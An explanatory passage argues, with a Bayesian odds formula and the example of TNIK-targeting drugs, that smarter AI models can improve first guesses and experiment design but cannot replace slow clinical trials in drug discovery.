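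odds after = odds before × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

P(D | H₁) is the probability of seeing the data if the first explanation is true, and P(D | H₂) is the probability of seeing them if the second is true. If the data are equally likely under both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the model reasons.

A stronger model could still help. It might find evidence in the existing data that favours one explanation, such as a genetic record that nobody had connected to the disease. It might also use the behaviour of similar proteins to make a better first guess, or design a cheaper experiment to tell the explanations apart. If these skills raised the share of drugs aimed at the right protein from 30% to 60%, trials would produce about twice as many useful drugs. But researchers would still have to run the trials to find out which drugs were aimed at the right protein.

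Greenblatt's best answer is that AI could do the measuring. He argues that models wouldn't need to be good at politics to transform the world if they were good enough at designing chips, robots and factories. The same robots could build and run laboratories, which would ease the shortage of laboratory capacity, and better instruments could record things biologists can't see today. This would quickly fill many gaps in cell biology, but it would do less to answer questions about what happens in patients over several years.

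A model built in 2031 could probably design a better molecule to block TNIK, the protein that rentosertib targets, than Insilico's software did. Determining whether blocking TNIK for a year slows the loss of lung function would still require results from a year-long trial.
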